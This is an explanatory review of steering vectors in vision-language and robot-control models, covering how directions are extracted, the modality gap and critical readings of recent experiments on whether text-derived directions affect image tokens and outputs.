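# Steering directions in vision-language models and whether they are shared across modalities

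## Steering directions, and what it would mean for one to be shared

A steering direction is a vector that a researcher adds to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to push its output towards some concept, such as a happier tone or a greater readiness to refuse. Researchers developed the technique on language models, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Models that handle both pictures and words, and models that control robots, have the same kind of internal vectors, so one direction might affect more than one kind of input or output. For example, a vector for "near" derived from sentences might change how a model describes a photograph, and might also slow down a robot arm.

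Steering requires access to a model's activations, so most experiments on this question use open models, with between 0.6 and 34 billion parameters. Much of the evidence comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

### How a picture gets into a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most have three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a language model (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. The projector, a small network, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the early VLM LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix $W$. It multiplies the encoder's vectors $Z$ to give $WZ$, whose vectors have the same number of coordinates as the language model's word vectors.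 The language model receives these vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as any slot in such a sequence, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a robot action.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, describes how LLaVA's developers started with a trained image encoder and a trained language model, froze both, and trained only the projector on captioned pictures. They then tuned the projector and part of the language model on conversations about images. Because the language model was frozen at first, the projector had to map pictures to representations that the model could already use. This is a reason to expect directions derived from text to have some effect on image tokens, but it is a weak one, because the training rewards correct captions and doesn't require a picture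 of a cup to be represented near the word "cup".

At every token position, the language model keeps a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, called the residual stream. Each layer takes $h$ as input, computes an update and adds it to $h$. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions and so lets the words of an answer depend on the image tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next word. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 remains part of the input to every later layer.

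### Two ways of producing an action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces commands for a robot. Developers usually build one by training a VLM further on robot demonstrations, and they have two common ways to get commands from it.

OpenVLA treats robot commands as words. Each action consists of seven numbers, which describe how the robot's hand should move and turn and what its gripper should do. OpenVLA divides each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins. If forward movements mostly lay between −2.56 and 2.56 centimetres, for example, each bin would cover a fifth of a millimetre. These bins replace the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary, and the model was trained on 970,000 robot episodes to predict the right bin as it would predict the next word. The same final layer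 therefore produces both commands and words.

Black and colleagues chose the other route for $\pi_0$. They attached an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to a VLM with 3 billion. The expert has weights of its own and reads the VLM's activations through attention. It starts from random noise in the shape of 50 future actions and removes the noise in ten steps, each of the form

$$A \leftarrow A + 0.1 \cdot u(A, o),$$

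where $A$ is the current draft of the actions, $o$ is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles) and $u$ is the correction that the network has learned to predict. The result is a set of continuous numbers, at up to 50 commands per second. The VLM processes the images and the instruction once, and the expert rereads the stored result at every step.

The designs now overlap. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes hybrids that developers train on action tokens before attaching an expert. The OpenVLA-OFT variant in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) keeps the language model but replaces its output layer with a small network that produces continuous actions.

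Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, argue that a VLM which serves only as a fixed condition for the action expert "decouples perception from control". Their model, JADE, feeds a compressed form of the current draft action back through the VLM at every step. On a benchmark with randomised scenes that were absent from training, JADE succeeded in 54.4% of attempts, 8.4 percentage points more than the $\pi_{0.5}$ model on which they built it. This result concerns performance, and the architecture alone does not settle whether a direction in the VLM governs the arm. A fixed set of activations can still contain an estimate of how far away the cup is, and an action expert can still make heavy use of that estimate.

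The expert design creates a practical difficulty. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that $\pi_0$ has no working text output, so nobody can ask it what is in front of the camera. The paper works around this by copying $\pi_0$'s backbone weights into an ordinary copy of the underlying VLM, whose language output is intact. The answers therefore come from a hybrid model that never controls the robot, and its output layer was not trained on activations altered by robot training.

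### Finding a direction and adding it

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), an early work on the technique, the researchers searched for a vector by optimisation. They kept the language model GPT-2 frozen and adjusted a vector until adding it made the model reproduce a chosen sentence. That gives one vector per sentence. To get one vector per concept, most researchers now take a difference of means:

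$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-)$$

Here $h^+$ is the activations on examples that have some property and $h^-$ is the activations on examples that lack it, all from the same layer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains that the two sets differ in the concept, so the subtraction isolates the direction that goes with it. The subtraction removes what the sets have in common, but it also keeps any other difference between them. If the sentences about near cups happen to be shorter, $v$ is partly a direction for short sentences. For this reason, *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of inputs per concept, with the two inputs in each pair differing as little as possible, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad".

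To steer, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite.

Suppose that a model had only three coordinates. Two sentences about a cup within reach give the activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 0), with mean (4, 2, 0). Two sentences about a cup out of reach give (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), with mean (1, 1, 0). The direction for "near" is then

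$$v = (4, 2, 0) - (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0).$$

If a new sentence has activation (2, 0, 0), steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the activation to (3.5, 0.5, 0), closer to those of the sentences about near cups. The later layers compute the rest of the output from the new activation.

To check how cleanly a direction separates the examples, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects every activation onto the line through the two means. With zero at the midpoint between the means, the near sentences in the example fall at about 0.3 and 2.8 and the far ones at about −1.3 and −1.9, so the groups do not overlap. Groups of real activations could often overlap, and the vector between their means would then describe the averages better than it describes any one example.

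The size of $\alpha$ means little by itself, because papers scale their vectors differently. Zeng and colleagues rescale each vector to length one, while Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, deliberately keep the original length of their mean-shift vectors. The usable range also varies within a single model. In UniAR, one of the models they studied, Zeng and colleagues steered text with strengths of up to 100 and images with strengths of 10 to 15, ending each range just past the point where the output became incoherent.

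A direction can also come from a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$ and uses it to decide whether the property is present. The probe's weights form a vector that can be added like any other direction. Gan and colleagues had fewer examples than coordinates, which lets a classifier separate almost any two groups of them, so they first compressed the activations to a few dimensions, trained the probe there and mapped its weights back to full size. Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may not be the one the model uses.

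A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and the $f_i$ give their strengths. Training penalises the strengths, so that only a few are above zero for any given input. Researchers then look for dictionary entries that become active on the concept they care about. Gan and colleagues used dictionaries with 16,000 to 32,000 entries and found fewer than ten per layer for a concept such as counting. They averaged the relevant ones into a single vector. Training an SAE costs a great deal of computation, and they relied on dictionaries that others had already published.

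All three methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and task identity as behaviours for which researchers have found approximately linear directions. The approximation may become poor far from ordinary activations, which would fit with the collapse of the output at high steering strengths.

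### What a small cosine can mean

Suppose now that the three-coordinate model also takes pictures. Pictures of near cups have the mean activation (4, 3, 10) and pictures of far cups (2, 1, 10), so the image-derived direction is (2, 2, 0). To compare it with the text-derived (3, 1, 0), researchers compute the cosine similarity, the product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

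Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Here it is 8 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.89.

Cosines this high are rare in real models, and a beginner is likely to underestimate the low ones. Two random vectors in a plane can easily have a cosine of 0.7. With thousands of coordinates, the cosine of two random vectors is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. In $d$ dimensions, its average is zero and its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. UniAR's activations have $d = 4096$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.016. Zeng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.20 between UniAR's text and image directions for "clean", which is about thirteen standard deviations above the average for random vectors.

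A cosine of 0.20 is still small, even though coincidence is a poor explanation for it. The two vectors are about 78 degrees apart, so adding a text vector of length one moves the activation by 0.20 along the image direction and by 0.98 at right angles to it.

The figure of thirteen standard deviations also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations are concentrated in a narrow cone. In UniAR's middle layers, two random text activations have an average cosine of 0.75, and a random text activation and a random image activation average 0.65, whatever they are about. A high cosine between raw activations is therefore no evidence of shared meaning. Differences of means avoid most of this problem, because the subtraction cancels the offset that pushes all activations to one side, but some of it may remain. If concept vectors effectively varied along only a hundred dimensions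 out of 4096, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.20 would be two standard deviations from zero. Comparing directions for unrelated concepts gives a safer baseline than $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same procedure gave −0.02 for size, so it does not inflate every cosine, which counts somewhat in favour of Zeng and colleagues.

### The modality gap

In the toy model, the third coordinate is 0 for every sentence and 10 for every picture. A picture of a near cup is therefore about 10 units from the sentences about near cups but less than 3 from the pictures of far cups, so the points cluster first by medium and then by meaning.

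In real models, image vectors and text vectors are also separated. *Mind the Gap* (2022) studied this separation in CLIP and named it the modality gap. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. With 5,000 captioned pictures, the image vectors and the text vectors occupied two completely separate regions, and a gap existed even before training. Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to the literature review in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), one explanation is that each encoder's vectors start out in their own narrow cone and training fails to merge the cones, while other experiments suggest that neither the starting conditions nor differences in the data are responsible.

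For steering, the shape of the gap matters more than its cause. Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions CLIP-style training separates the two media by one constant vector at right angles to the embeddings. A constant vector drops out of any difference of means, as the 10 did above, so text and images could then have the same concept directions despite the gap. The gap seems more complicated in practice, since *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the two averages explains most of it but not all. The rest is information that only one medium carries, which occupies subspaces separate from the one for information that text and images share.

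Those results concern paired encoders, which differ from a language model that takes image tokens as input. But Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in unified multimodal models, which generate both text and images with the same weights. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is about 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as it is from the average sad image. A wide gap is thus compatible with shared directions but does not guarantee them, since the image representations could be rotated relative to the text representations as well as shifted.

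### Three questions inside the word "shared"

When a paper reports that a direction is shared between modalities, it may be answering any of three questions.

One question is whether a direction from text works on image tokens. Gan and colleagues test this by adding a vector from a text-only language model to the image positions of a VLM built on that model. Their test doesn't fully settle the question because the output is always text. Later words draw on the image tokens through attention, so a vector for "near" might make the word "near" more likely, whatever the picture shows.

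Another question is whether a direction works on two kinds of output. Testing this requires a model that generates both text and images, so Zeng and colleagues use unified models. They add the same vector to either the text tokens or the image tokens that a model is generating. If steering worked in both cases, it would show that the direction has a related meaning in both processes. Each run steers only one process, so the experiment cannot show that one drives the other.

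The hardest question to answer is whether a single direction controls both what a model reports seeing and what it does. Testing this requires a model whose reports and actions experimenters can compare in the same situation. A positive answer to either of the other questions does not imply a positive answer to this one, because a text vector could change every description of a cup without changing how the robot arm moves.

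Consider a robot that reaches for a cup. A camera shows the scene, the model can answer the question "How far away is the cup?", and the arm slows down as the hand gets close. An experimenter adds a vector for "near" while the cup is in fact far away. The answer changes to "close" and the arm slows down too early. At least three internal structures would produce this result:

```
SEPARATE DIRECTIONS
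   direction A  -->  distance estimate  -->  answer: "close"
   direction B  -->  arm slows down

CHAIN
   direction C  -->  distance estimate  -->  answer: "close"

-->  arm slows down

COMMON SOURCE
   direction D  -->  distance estimate  -->  answer: "close"
   direction D  -->  arm slows down
```

Separate directions belong on this list even though the experimenter added only one vector, because a difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose the vector comes from recordings of the robot at work, in which the arm is slow exactly when the cup is near. The difference of means is then a blend of A and B, and adding it changes both the answer and the arm's speed, even though the two are unrelated inside the model.

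In a chain, the arm slows down because the model's estimate of the distance has changed. Correcting the estimate would correct the movement, and the robot's answer about how far away the cup is would be a fair guide to what the arm is about to do. With a common source, steering also changes both the answer and the movement, but the movement does not depend on the estimate. D might be something like general caution, which shortens estimated distances and separately slows the arm. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by adding the vector while holding the estimate at its original value. The arm would then move at its normal speed in a chain, but would still slow down with a common source.

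Claims about directions also differ in strength. The distance to the cup is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A direction is necessary for the slowing if removing it keeps the arm from slowing down near the cup. It is sufficient if adding it makes the arm slow down when the cup is far away.

None of these follows from the others. A probe may accurately predict the distance from activations that the action expert does not use. A direction may be sufficient without being necessary, because the model stores the same information elsewhere and the arm still slows down on time when the direction is removed. Removing a direction can also disturb the arm's movement merely because it damages the activations in general, which is a reason to remove a random direction as well and compare the effects.

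## Directions that change how a model answers questions about pictures

The VLMs that Gan and colleagues steered with text-derived vectors started with the weights of text-only language models. The PaliGemma 2 models, for example, are built on the Gemma 2 language models. Training on images then adjusts those weights, but a direction related to position or number in the language model may still have a similar role in the VLM.

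### Vectors from a text-only model

Gan and colleagues extracted vectors for four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each concept, they collected 20 short sentences and marked the word that expresses it, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". The difference-of-means vector is the average activation on the marked words minus the average on the other words in the same sentences. For the SAE vector, they used another language model, o3-mini, to discard active dictionary entries whose descriptions did not fit the concept. They trained the linear probe to distinguish the marked words from the others.

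Each of these vectors represents a whole category rather than any one member of it. The spatial vector averages over "on", "under" and similar words, so it has no obvious way to favour "left" over "right", and the counting vector does not single out "three". If adding such a vector raises accuracy, it must do so without supplying the answer, perhaps by making the model give more weight to positions or quantities.

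The experimenters added the vectors to the image tokens, to the words of the question or to both, but never to the token the model was generating. To choose the layer and the strength, they tried six strengths at each of 16 middle layers on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images. They kept the combination with the highest accuracy and tested it on 150 other questions. Vectors of length one needed strengths of 10 to 60 in PaliGemma 2, but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, a VLM built on Llama 3.1, because the activations in Idefics3 are much smaller. For spatial questions in the smallest model, the best combination was the lowest layer and the greatest strength they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one.

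### Where the gains come from

The table gives the accuracy on the 150 test questions, in per cent, with the difference-of-means vectors and with prompting.

| Model | Task | No steering | Vector on question | Vector on image | Vector on both | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Spatial relations | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Spatial relations | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
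| Idefics3-8B | Spatial relations | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

The largest gain on spatial relations is 7.3 percentage points, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. The largest gain on counting is 3.3 points, or five answers. In their abstract, Gan and colleagues credit the counting gain to the difference of means, but in their detailed results it comes from the SAE vector in PaliGemma2-3B, and the difference of means gives at most 2.7 points. Gains of a few answers could easily be due to chance.

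Where the vector was added is more relevant to whether directions are shared across modalities. On spatial relations, adding it to the words of the question raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.3 points in the three models, while adding it to the image tokens alone changed accuracy by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points. Much of the headline result therefore comes from adding a text vector to text, which would work even if the model represented pictures entirely differently. On counting, adding the vector to the image tokens worked slightly better, but the difference was one to three questions.

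The vectors compare more favourably with prompting. GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions for each concept, and the experimenters kept the one that worked best on the training questions. One instruction was "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other." On the test questions, prompting changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.0 points, so adding the spatial vector isn't the same as asking the model to think about space. However, the vectors benefited from a larger search, which covered 96 combinations of layer and strength for each choice of position.

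Gan and colleagues then applied the vectors to five other datasets, keeping the layers and strengths they had chosen on CV-Bench. They chose only the position (image, question or both) again, using 25 or 50 examples from each dataset. Averaged over datasets and models, accuracy rose by 7.6 points with the difference of means, 6.0 with the SAE vectors, 3.9 with the probes and 1.0 with prompting.

Results varied widely around these averages. On What'sUp-A, a set of photographs of two household objects, the difference of means raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy from 62.7% to 75.4% but lowered Idefics3's by 0.3 points. On What'sUp-B, a similar set in which the objects are closer in size, Idefics3 gained 11.5 points and PaliGemma2-3B lost 0.3. The largest change by far was on CLEVR, which consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to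 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain from the difference of means falls to about 4.6 points.

The jump on CLEVR is hard to attribute to better vision. Before steering, Idefics3 scored 66.5% on Super-CLEVR, a harder version of the same task, but only 59.8% on CLEVR. A model that can count in the harder scenes should be able to count in the easier ones, so something other than vision probably lowered its CLEVR score, perhaps a bias in how it answered that kind of question. A vector made from number words might well correct such a bias without changing how the model represents the scene.

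The same doubt applies to the other results. Accuracy can rise because the vector strengthens the visual concept or because it weakens a bias, such as a preference for the first option in a multiple-choice question. A norm-matched random control (a random vector of the same length) would help distinguish these explanations, but Gan and colleagues report none. They do report results for vectors that don't match the concept being tested. In PaliGemma2-3B, the attribute vector, which comes from words like "red" and "beautiful", also improved answers about spatial relations, and the entity vector did so to a lesser extent. Gan and colleagues suggest that a model locates objects better when it identifies them better. But all four vectors were computed by subtracting the average of much the same everyday words, so they may share a component that helps regardless of the concept.

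There is at least some reason to expect transfer between a language model and the VLM built on it, because they share an origin. In *L2V-CoT* (AAAI 2026), Zhan, Tang and colleagues attempted a transfer between models with different backbones. Their vector for step-by-step reasoning is the difference between the mean activations for a language model's step-by-step answers and for its direct ones. Because the VLM's activations may have a different number of coordinates, they apply a Fourier transform across the vector's coordinates, keep the low frequencies, resample the result to the VLM's width and restore the vector's original norm. In four VLMs, the average score on five visual reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.8 to 4.6 points, slightly more than with fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

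It isn't clear why this should work, because the order of the coordinates in a transformer is arbitrary. Renumbering them consistently throughout the model changes which patterns count as low-frequency but leaves the output unchanged, and the hundredth coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth in another. The main results compare the method with prompting, fine-tuning and merging the weights of two models, but not with a random vector of the same length. The benchmark gains also concern how the model reasons towards an answer, and a model could reason at greater length about a picture without perceiving it differently.

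### Replacing one colour with another

Colours allow a more specific test, because a vector for "red" should produce one particular answer. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector from the text-only model to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the most likely answer changed to orange, which peaked at a strength of 50, and then to red above 75. For a green image, the answer changed to teal and then to blue. The intermediate colours suggest that the vector combined with the colour already present in the image tokens, since a vector that only made the word "red" more likely might be expected to change the answer directly from yellow to red. Another possible explanation is that the model may represent the words for neighbouring colours by similar vectors. The paper gives five such examples, too few to establish how reliably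 the method works.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, ran a larger test with vectors taken from images. To get a vector for red, they averaged the image tokens that covered red shapes in simple drawings, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length one. They then swapped one concept for another. If $v_A$ is the vector for the colour in the picture and $v_B$ the vector for the new colour, every image token $h$ becomes

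$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

The product $h \cdot v_A$ measures how much of the old colour the token contains. The formula removes that amount along $v_A$ and adds the same amount along $v_B$. Suppose red is the direction (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0) and a token covering a rose is (4, 1, 7). The token contains 4 units of red, so the swap turns it into (0, 5, 7). A background token (0.1, 1, 7) contains almost no red, so it hardly changes. If the two vectors overlap, the swap is incomplete, because the component along $v_A$ after the swap is its old value multiplied by $\cos(v_A, v_B)$.

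The experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength, because each token determines its own. *SteerVLM* (2025) replaces the fixed vector with a learned module, which can adapt to the input in more complicated ways. But its success is weaker evidence about the directions the VLM already had, since training may have introduced new ones.

Savietto and colleagues applied the swap where the image tokens enter the language model. They tested it on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, and asked each of three VLMs to name the object's colour before and after the swap. They also tested vectors for combinations such as "red square" on drawings with several shapes, and vectors for shapes alone on photographs. For comparison, they repeated each test with the weights of linear probes. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

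| Test | Source of vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Colours in photographs | Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colour and shape in drawings | Average | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |
| Colour and shape in drawings | Probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes in photographs | Average | 19.7 | 1.1 | 25.8 |
| Shapes in photographs | Probe | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

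The colour vectors came from drawings in which each colour had a single exact shade, but they also worked on photographs with ordinary lighting. The test with combinations of colour and shape is more informative about perception, because the model could answer only yes or no. After a swap from "red square" to "blue triangle", it had to answer yes when asked about a blue triangle, no when asked about a red square, and still answer correctly about a third object. A vector that only made the word "blue" more likely would not produce this pattern, and neither would a general tendency to answer yes.

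Shapes were much harder to swap in photographs, so success with one kind of concept does not guarantee success with another. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a flat, isolated square in a drawing differs too much from the squarish objects in real scenes, whereas a colour looks much the same in both.

The vectors are also related to the mistakes the models make without steering. The models had to say whether a particular shape, such as a purple heart, was present in drawings with 2 to 40 coloured shapes. Their accuracy fell as the cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of the most similar other shape increased. When the target was present, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97. However, shapes with similar vectors also share a colour or outline, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the overlap between the vectors causes the errors.

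These results all concern pictures as inputs. Unlike experiments on unified multimodal models, the study did not apply the image-derived vectors to text.

### Information that is present but does not decide the answer

In the colour test, the probes classified the colours in new drawings correctly at least 99% of the time in all three models, but swapping along their weights changed the reported colour in only 3.7% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. A possible explanation is that a probe can find directions that the model does not use. Savietto and colleagues found that restricting the probes to the main dimensions along which colours and shapes vary raised the success rate of the swaps to 32.2%, 92.0% and 16.3% in the three models, which fits this explanation.

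A VLM can also contain accurate information about a picture and still give the wrong answer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on pictures of familiar things edited to have unfamiliar colours, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow", either because they had not encoded the blue or because what they had learned about bananas overrode it. To find out which, the researchers converted the activation at every layer into scores for words, as the model itself does after its last layer, and compared the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at each layer. In the last layer, the colour in the picture scored higher than the usual colour in 58% to 96% of the 493 examples, depending on the model.

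Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the colour from the activations. In each of seven models, a probe about a tenth of the way through the network distinguished the attributes with an AUC of at least 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They conclude that the models make these mistakes in arbitrating between the picture and prior knowledge, not in perceiving the picture.

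The probes are good evidence that information about the colour is present when the model gets the answer wrong. They are weaker evidence that later layers can use that information, because accurate probes did badly at swapping colours. The paper's argument from correlations is also less convincing than it looks. Across seven models, the success rate correlates at 0.847 with the gap between the scores for the two colours in the last layer, and at only 0.198 with how strongly the activations distinguish the edited picture from the normal one. But the colour with the higher score in the last layer is the model's preferred answer, so the first correlation is close to being true by definition.

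Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, provides causal evidence. The researchers gave a model a picture of a blue banana and replaced its activations at one layer with those from a run on a yellow banana. In nine models, this changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the image tokens reproduced most or all of the effect, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. The image tokens at that layer therefore carry the information that decides the answer in most cases. The experiment tells us less about the mistakes, because when a model had already called the blue banana yellow, patching could not change its answer to the usual colour.

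For steering, they added the difference of means between edited and normal pictures at every position. They tested it on 293 examples in three models:

- In LLaVA-1.5, six answers improved and two got worse.
- In InternVL2, sixteen improved and six got worse.
- In Qwen2-VL, eleven improved and one got worse.

These are net gains of 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points at the best of five layers. A more complicated method based on SAEs gained 2.0 to 3.8 points. Steering worked best early in the network. In InternVL2, it gained 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26, where the score for the colour in the picture typically overtakes the other score.

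The edited pictures show many objects in many colours, so this vector doesn't represent blue. It may represent something like "this object has an unusual colour", which could make the model rely more on the picture. It may also contain traces of the editing. The gains are too small to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a direction can affect which source of information a model follows without specifying the answer.

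### Marking the object that a question is about

A question can also change the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image so that the image tokens could take in information from it. They found that the models mark the objects a question refers to, and named this mark a "reference representation". If the question is "How many shapes are red?", the mark appears on the tokens that cover a red heart but not on those that cover a green triangle.

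To extract the direction, the researchers ran the model twice on the same picture, once with a question that made the heart relevant and once with a question that made it irrelevant. They subtracted the heart's activations in the irrelevant run from those in the relevant run, then averaged the differences over many pictures. Because the pixels are identical in both runs, the heart's colour and shape largely cancel out. This controls for much more than comparing different sentences or different images does.

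Suppose a picture contains one green shape and a blue cross, and the question is how many green shapes there are. Adding the vector to the tokens that cover the blue cross can change the answer from 1 to 2, and subtracting it from those that cover the green shape can change the answer from 1 to 0. When the question is which object is to the left of a circle, subtracting the vector from that object's tokens and adding it to those of the object on the right can make the model name the wrong object. On examples that Qwen2.5-VL 7B had already answered correctly, these interventions succeeded in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all yes/no and spatial cases.

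Song and colleagues compared their steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, a control missing from the experiments with text-derived vectors. The random vectors did consistently worse. At large strengths, they sometimes changed 1 to 0 or "yes" to "no", probably because damaging an object's representation is enough to make the model miss it. Such damage is less likely to change 1 to 2. The effect of a steering vector also depends on which object receives it, and the same vector can lead to a number, a "yes" or the name of a shape. A general bias toward particular answers would not explain this.

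A vector from one task usually worked on the others, but the vector from spatial questions did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from drawings also worked on 100 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers repeated the experiments with InternVL3 8B, but they had to leave out negated questions such as "How many not circle shapes?" to get good vectors for counting and yes/no questions.

The reference representation is by construction shared between modalities in one sense, because words determine where it appears among the image tokens. However, it is not a visual concept like red, and the experiments don't test whether the same direction marks relevant words in a text. They do show that a direction found in image tokens inside the language model need not come from the picture alone.

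The question also affects how strongly a model represents visual concepts. Song and colleagues built vectors for colours and shapes using the averaging method of Savietto and colleagues, then measured how strongly each object's tokens pointed along them. An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the component for the object's own shape and had little effect on the one for its colour, while an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. In spatial questions, the colour and shape components of the relevant object grew stronger in the late layers, several layers after a probe could first detect the reference mark. To test whether these late changes affected the answer, the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onwards, so that later layers could use them but not update them. This narrowed the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong colour,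 even when they froze the tokens only in the last few layers.

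## Whether internal features respond to text, to images or to both

The reference mark that Song and colleagues found shows that words can change image tokens, but not whether a VLM uses the same features for the content of pictures and text. Some researchers study this by recording which inputs a feature responds to, and they mostly find features that respond to one modality. Others change the activations and observe the output, and they find more sharing, especially at text positions.

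### Regions that contain both image and text tokens

In *Through the LENS* (2026), Kachko, Lapid and colleagues divided the activations of two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, into regions. Their motivation was that an activation may need thousands of coordinates in general but only a few once its approximate location is known. They fed captioned pictures to the models and recorded activations at three layers of each. A picture produces many more tokens than a caption, so they sampled equal numbers from both, at most ten of each per pair. For each layer, they then fitted a statistical model with 8,192 regions, in which an activation $x$ in region $k$ has the form

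$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the ten columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which its members vary most, $z$ is the position along those directions and $\epsilon$ is noise. Each region has its own small set of directions, whereas an SAE has one dictionary for the whole space.

The researchers assigned every activation to the region most likely to have produced it. They called a region text-dominated if at least 80% of its activations came from text, vision-dominated if at least 80% came from images, and mixed otherwise. For example, a region with 85 image activations out of 100 is vision-dominated, and one with 75 is mixed. The table gives the number of mixed regions out of 8,192.

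| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In LLaVA, text and images start in separate regions and gradually mix. In Qwen3-VL, they mix early, separate again and mix slightly more towards the end. Kachko and colleagues link this difference to how images enter the model. LLaVA receives image tokens once, at the input, while Qwen3-VL also adds visual features from several levels of its encoder to the early layers of the language model. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so comparing these two models can't isolate the cause.

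Both patterns held when the researchers varied the threshold between 70% and 90%. The counts depend more on such choices. In LLaVA, for example, dividing the space into fewer, larger regions raised the share of mixed regions.

At most 6% of the regions were mixed at any layer, but the rest don't necessarily represent concepts that belong to one modality, because a region that counts as text-dominated can still contain up to a fifth image tokens. Mixed regions don't always represent shared concepts either. One in Qwen3-VL contained image patches of polar bears and captions about them, but the automatic label of another described only uses of the word "so".

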